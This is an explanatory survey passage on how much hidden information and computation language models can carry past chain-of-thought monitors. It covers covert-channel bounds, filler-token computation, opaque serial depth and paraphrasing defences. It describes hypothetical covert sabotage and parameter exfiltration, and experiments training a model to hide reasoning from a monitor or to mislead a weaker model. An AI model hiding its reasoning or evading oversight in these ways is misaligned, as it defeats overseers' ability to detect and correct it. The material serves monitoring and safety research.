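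Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to supplement capacity. It defines which messages a system will tolerate by their length, the time they take, and how accurately they arrive. For example, a rule might prohibit any 10-bit message from getting through within an hour with more than 50% accuracy. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive information. For a reasoning trace, the number of tokens is the natural replacement for time, because a model can use hidden information only after writing the text that carries it.

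*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that are in danger only if information keeps flowing at a high enough rate. An average rate is the wrong measure for the first kind. A reasoning model can belong to either, depending on the harm. One hidden bit about whether it is being tested could invalidate a safety evaluation, while a covert research project would need a steady supply of hidden results.

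### Thresholds in bits per second

The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, include numerical guidelines for covert channels. They classify a channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, which was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The reasoning was that a system that can leak information that fast is hardly secure. The Orange Book accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because removing them could be impractical.

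These thresholds applied to systems that stored classified information and served users with different clearance levels. The worry was that a malicious program with access to secret files would pass them to a user without clearance to see them. At 1 bit per second, a program could leak 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes. That is slow for copying an archive but enough for 675 encryption keys of 128 bits each.

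An agent that writes 50 tokens per second at the 2023 limit would leak 0.6 bits per second, so it would meet the Orange Book's lower threshold. This is very weak evidence about whether its hidden reasoning is dangerous, because the threshold reflects how hard it was to close channels in 1980s computers and the kind of secrets they held. Also, a slow model and a fast one that write the same trace have the same number of hidden bits to work with, even though their rates per second differ.

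The Orange Book notes, as do Moskowitz and Kang, that reducing a leak usually reduces performance too. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which 15 users must all agree before an update goes through. One of them can send secret bits to the user who requested the update by choosing when to refuse. The system can disguise these signals by making the others refuse at random. If each user refuses 10% of the time, an honest update takes about five attempts on average, and the formula for this type of channel gives a capacity of 0.15 bits per attempt. At 30%, the capacity falls to about 0.005 bits, but an honest update takes about 210 attempts. A developer who paraphrases reasoning traces more often or more aggressively faces a similar trade-off, but nobody has measured it.

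### What a small bound can still prevent

A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte strongly protects against bulk data leaks. Hiding one gigabyte in a model's text at that rate would take about 670 billion tokens. The limit also makes it hard to keep detailed hidden notes over a long project. An agent's context window of 100,000 tokens could hold only 1,200 hidden bits, and every update to the notes would use some of the hidden capacity of the text the agent was writing.

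The protection also helps against harm that requires many separate acts of hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider a model that would have to sabotage many research papers to be dangerous, and would have to think carefully about each one. If paraphrasing removes the hidden thinking, the sabotage should become less effective or stop. An overseer can run the model with and without paraphrasing on a sample of tasks and check whether the results differ substantially. The overseer doesn't need to catch every case, because the sabotage has to succeed many times to be dangerous.

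The same check gives little protection against a model that uses hidden reasoning once, for something very harmful. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely reasons covertly but does so to copy its parameters out of the company. A sample of tasks would probably miss that one occasion, and the average rate could be low even if the attempt succeeded.

It is therefore reasonable to call encoded reasoning "mostly useless" when the feared task needs a lot of new hidden information, the developer rewrites the trace every sentence or two, and an overseer can learn enough to act from the conclusions that remain in plain words. The description doesn't fit when a few bits are enough to change a decision, or when the model can finish its hidden work between rewrites.

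### The form a threshold should take

A developer who wants to say that a model's hidden capacity is low enough should start from a particular harm and work back to the rate. The threshold needs a message length, a number of tokens, and the largest acceptable chance that the message gets through. For $n$ hidden bits and at most $T$ tokens, the requirement is

$$\Pr(\hat M=M\ \text{within}\ T\ \text{tokens})\le p$$

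It should also state how often the paraphraser acts. If the smallest hidden result that would help the model has $b$ bits, then the capacity within each piece should be smaller than that:

$$r_{\text{before}}\,k<b$$

With $r_{\text{before}}=0.81$ and $b=30$, the developer would have to rewrite the trace at least once every 37 tokens. If a one-bit result is enough to help, no practical rewriting schedule is frequent enough, and the developer needs another defence.

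It makes a large difference whether a developer limits the chance of a leak or the average amount leaked. Suppose the harm is the leak of a random 128-bit key by an agent that writes at most 100,000 tokens. The 2023 limit allows 1,200 bits, enough for nine such keys. Reducing the rate by a factor of 100 would leave 12 bits, less than a tenth of the key's length, but by Fano's inequality, a channel with that total capacity could still deliver the whole key up to 9.7% of the time. To guarantee a chance of at most one in a thousand through capacity alone, the developer would have to limit the whole trace to about 0.12 bits, 10,000 times below the 2023 limit.

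Testing the chance directly is more practical. If a reader recovered none of the keys planted in 3,000 full-length traces, the success rate for that code and reader would be below about one in a thousand at 95% confidence. The test would use up to 300 million tokens, and the developer would have to repeat it for other codes and stronger readers, and after each change to the model or the paraphraser.

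## Hidden computation that needs no hidden message

A small bound on the hidden bits in a reasoning trace doesn't rule out useful covert reasoning, because every transformer can also carry information between tokens in its activations, the many internal numbers it computes in every layer. The model stores some of these numbers at each token and can use them again at later tokens, without the information passing through the choice of words.

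Researchers study this path by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between a question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, so its entropy is zero and it cannot carry a message. If a model answers more questions correctly with filler than without, the gain must come from something other than hidden bits. Karpov's condition with 400 full stops controlled for this effect.

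### What filler adds

The model's computation can be drawn as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell can use results from the row below, in its own column or any column to the left. In a model with 100 layers, 50 filler tokens add 5,000 cells. But each dependent step moves up one row, so no chain of them can be longer than 100 steps, however many columns there are. The model can bring a result back to the bottom row only by writing a token that depends on it, and a fixed filler token carries no result.

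Filler therefore helps with work that the model can do in parallel. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the model can look up each number in a different column and add them in a higher row. Filler doesn't help a model follow 500 instructions if each depends on the result of the one before and there is no shortcut.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) draws the same distinction: extra tokens widen the parallel computation but don't let a model solve problems that need more serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and enough filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit,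 so they don't settle which problems a particular 100-layer model can solve.

The ability to use filler without special training seems to be recent. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 when they replaced traces with full stops. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use filler, but only after training on examples designed for the purpose. By 2025, Greenblatt had found that leading models benefited without such training. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

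### A test of 13 models

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) compared 13 models with and without filler. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the model had to answer immediately, without a trace. With filler, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between each question and its answer, including in the examples. The two main tasks, with 1,000 problems each, were multiplying four-digit numbers and evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

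| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

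With 1,000 problems, each figure has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the smallest changes could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but its interface did not let the researchers insert the filler themselves, which may have skewed which answers they could count. All the gains are small compared with those from a written trace.

The kind of filler also mattered. On multiplication, counting did not help Qwen3-235B but some other sequences did, and the best ones depended on how many solved examples came first. Some of the benefit may not come from work on the question. In one multiplication test without examples, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from using the question or anything else before them.

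The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 another task to do alongside the multiplication. The system prompt told it to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the products it wrote out was no lower than usual. Filler made no significant difference on two harder conditions, which involved remainders after division by 3 and by 7. Checking whether a product is odd takes little computation because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd-product condition but became much worse at the multiplication itself. The researchers had told both models what to do, so the results show that the models can do unseen work but aren't evidence that they tend to deceive a monitor.

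### Training a model to work on one question inside another

More worryingly, a model could use a sensible-looking trace about one question to work on another. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do this with reinforcement learning. The model received two school maths questions in one prompt and wrote a trace for each. It earned a reward for getting the second answer right and lost part of it if GPT-4o found material about the second question in the first trace.

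The model reached 96.5% accuracy on the second question with almost no content in its first traces. Deleting the first trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing the trace with a single random token restored it. The model had come to rely on having a token in that position, regardless of which one. A second reward encouraged the model to move its reasoning from the second trace into the first. The model instead lengthened the first trace with more reasoning about the first question, and deleting that trace did not lower accuracy on the second question.

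The model thus never learned to work on the second question within the first trace. This is only moderate evidence that such training would fail in general, because the model had easier ways to earn the reward and could still reason openly about the second question afterwards. In a separate experiment that rewarded traces for misleading a weaker model, the model learned to use some visible words as private signals. Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning on examples gave Qwen3-235B an advantage from plain filler that lasted at test time.

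### What the model stores at the dots

Brauer and colleagues directly examined the activations of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as one would expect if the model uses filler to work on the question.

The researchers then took pairs of problems such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", in which the number to add was the same but the fact to look up differed. Both problems ended in 100 dots, and the researchers copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into the other without changing the text. The answer matching the copied fact rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for its next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Identical rows of dots can therefore hold different information that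 the model uses.

Brauer and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer and position into the tokens they most resembled. When the model worked on the equations without filler, the intermediate results appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before it wrote that result down. This fits the grid picture, in which filler spreads one pass through the network over more columns rather than acting as a silent chain of thought.

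An overseer with access to the activations may be able to read this hidden computation. One procedure recovered the intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time without labelled examples, using another language model to pick them from a list of candidate tokens. The tasks had one or two clear intermediate values, so real reasoning would probably be much harder to decode.

In principle, any text could serve as filler, including a paraphrased trace about a harmless topic. Rewording would then offer little protection, because the new words would give the model just as many positions to compute in. However, Baherwani and colleagues did not test ordinary reasoning text as filler.

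### Swapping traces between questions

Sullivan and Koller tested whether their models used reasoning traces merely as filler. They had trained three models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems, with several training runs per model. For each run, they collected 128 traces and sorted them into ten groups by length. They replaced each trace with each of five others from the same group, taken from different questions, and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. Each replacement was about as long as the original, so it gave the model about as many positions to compute in. If only the number of tokens mattered, the swap would make little difference.

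The probability of the original answer fell in every run. The average drop ranged from 0.05 in one Gemma run to 0.92 in one Qwen run. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the models were not reasoning invisibly.

The swap shows that the models depended on what their traces contained. But a trace from another question leads towards a different answer, which the model may copy, so a row of dots of the same length would have been a fairer comparison. The test also can't rule out hidden computation alongside the visible steps, because a model that did both would still do badly with the wrong trace. And since the swap removes the wording and the meaning together, it can't show whether the useful content was readable or encoded.

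### Opaque serial depth

Filler cannot lengthen a chain of dependent steps, so the network's depth limits how long such a chain can be between tokens. Counting layers measures depth only roughly, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead measures the depth of the network rewritten as a circuit of simple gates with at most two inputs each. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers has depth 3, because the gates can add them in pairs to get four sums, then two, then one.

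The depth of a network that computes a function $f$ is the depth of the shallowest such circuit:

$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths }P\text{ in }C}\text{Length}(P)$$

The minimum is over circuits $C$ of reasonable size, which excludes a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. One then marks the points in the computation that people can read, which in an ordinary model are the tokens. If $f^u$ is the function that computes readable point $u$ from earlier readable points, the opaque serial depth is

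$$D=\max_u \text{Depth}(f^u)$$

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes it gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of $11{,}322+20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, less than 0.2%, so filler can double the number of positions and leave the depth almost unchanged.

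Depth matters for covert planning because, if widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that deeper computations can. One such problem is a standard mathematical version of planning, in which an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain results.

The definition leaves open what counts as readable, and Sheffield and colleagues propose a specific rule. Pre-training must have given the model's outputs a human-understandable form, such as text or code. The developer must not have added new kinds of output, or modified the model to treat its outputs as a different type of data. A developer can apply this rule before training, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the result, even if it makes the traces illegible. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers and activations of width $w$, their measure is roughly

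$$D\approx L\big(4\lceil\log_2 w\rceil+\lceil\log_2 T\rceil+17\big)$$

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 8,600 steps. Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates than Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so they get lower depths, such as 1,954 instead of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B. Depths are therefore comparable between models only under the same definition. Their measure can also overstate a model's ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scores high mainly because of a long but trivial calculation that rescales a few numbers.

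### How depth and bits per token fit together

Opaque serial depth treats every ordinary token as readable, even if its wording secretly carries an intermediate result. Bits per token measure that leak. Depth limits how many steps a model can take between readable tokens, while hidden capacity limits how much secret state it can carry through those tokens to continue afterwards. If a model passes a hidden result through the text $N$ times, its longest covert chain is at most about

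$$(N+1)\,D$$

steps. Take a depth of 10,000 and the trace of 19,500 tokens from earlier, in which a model could hide at most seven 30-bit results at the 2023 limit. The longest covert chain is then 80,000 elementary steps. With no hidden capacity it would be 10,000, and if every token could pass on a hidden result it would be about 195 million. These are single operations such as additions, so a step of reasoning in the everyday sense may take thousands of them.

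Neither measure limits how much a model can do in parallel or how well it uses its depth. With its reasoning turned off and no filler, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems in the July study, compared with 45.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-5.5 was another model whose interface did not let the researchers insert text. Still, a model that can do a task in one pass does not need to hide intermediate steps in its trace.

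### Models that pass continuous states

Some designs let a model send its activations back to the first layer without converting them into a word. In Meta's COCONUT, the model's final activations become the input to the next reasoning step. If they consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, one step can pass on up to 65,536 bits, more than five million times the 2023 limit of 0.012 bits per token. A model probably can't use all those bits reliably, but 0.1% of them would still exceed the 15 bits of an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

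There are no words here for a paraphraser to rewrite. Some designs produce ordinary text at the same time, and a measured bound on that text could be perfectly correct. It would just have no bearing on the reasoning that passes through the activations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque depth grows in several designs, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of steps in the trace:

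| Design | What carries hidden state forward | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Stored activations, only to higher layers | $L(\log T+\log w)$ |
| Recurrent network | A state that each layer updates at every token | $(L+T)\log w$ |
| Continuous reasoning steps | Final activations, back to the first layer | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log w)$ |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Activations saved between tasks | No fixed limit |

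With 1,000 continuous steps, the depth is about 1,000 times that of a single pass. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before writing each token, so four loops roughly quadruple the depth. The model still has to write a token before it can start the next set of loops, so the bound on bits per token remains relevant.

A reasoning trace can also have a large opaque depth while carrying few bits. In abstract chain of thought, the model reasons in newly invented tokens, and the vocabulary limits how many bits each token can carry. Sheffield and colleagues count the whole abstract trace as opaque because its tokens have no meaning in human language. They also discuss an alternative definition, based only on the number of bits, that would treat the trace like ordinary text.

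Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often interpret the continuous states in one such model, DiffusionGemma. Sheffield and colleagues doubt this can fully replace readable traces and expect it to work less well as models grow.

### The depth of current models

By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, no open-weight model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. They estimate that depth will double every three to four years if that trend continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

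The most specific public statement about closed models comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sheffield and colleagues report him saying that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he measures depth between written tokens, his statement rules out long chains of continuous reasoning, which would multiply that depth by hundreds or thousands. It doesn't give an absolute depth, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's.

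The statement is also consistent with an increase in depth. Some reports suggest that Astra uses a looped transformer, and its traces are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible cause but say the reason is unclear. If the models before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. With the same number of hidden bits per token, its longest covert chain would also be two or three times as long.
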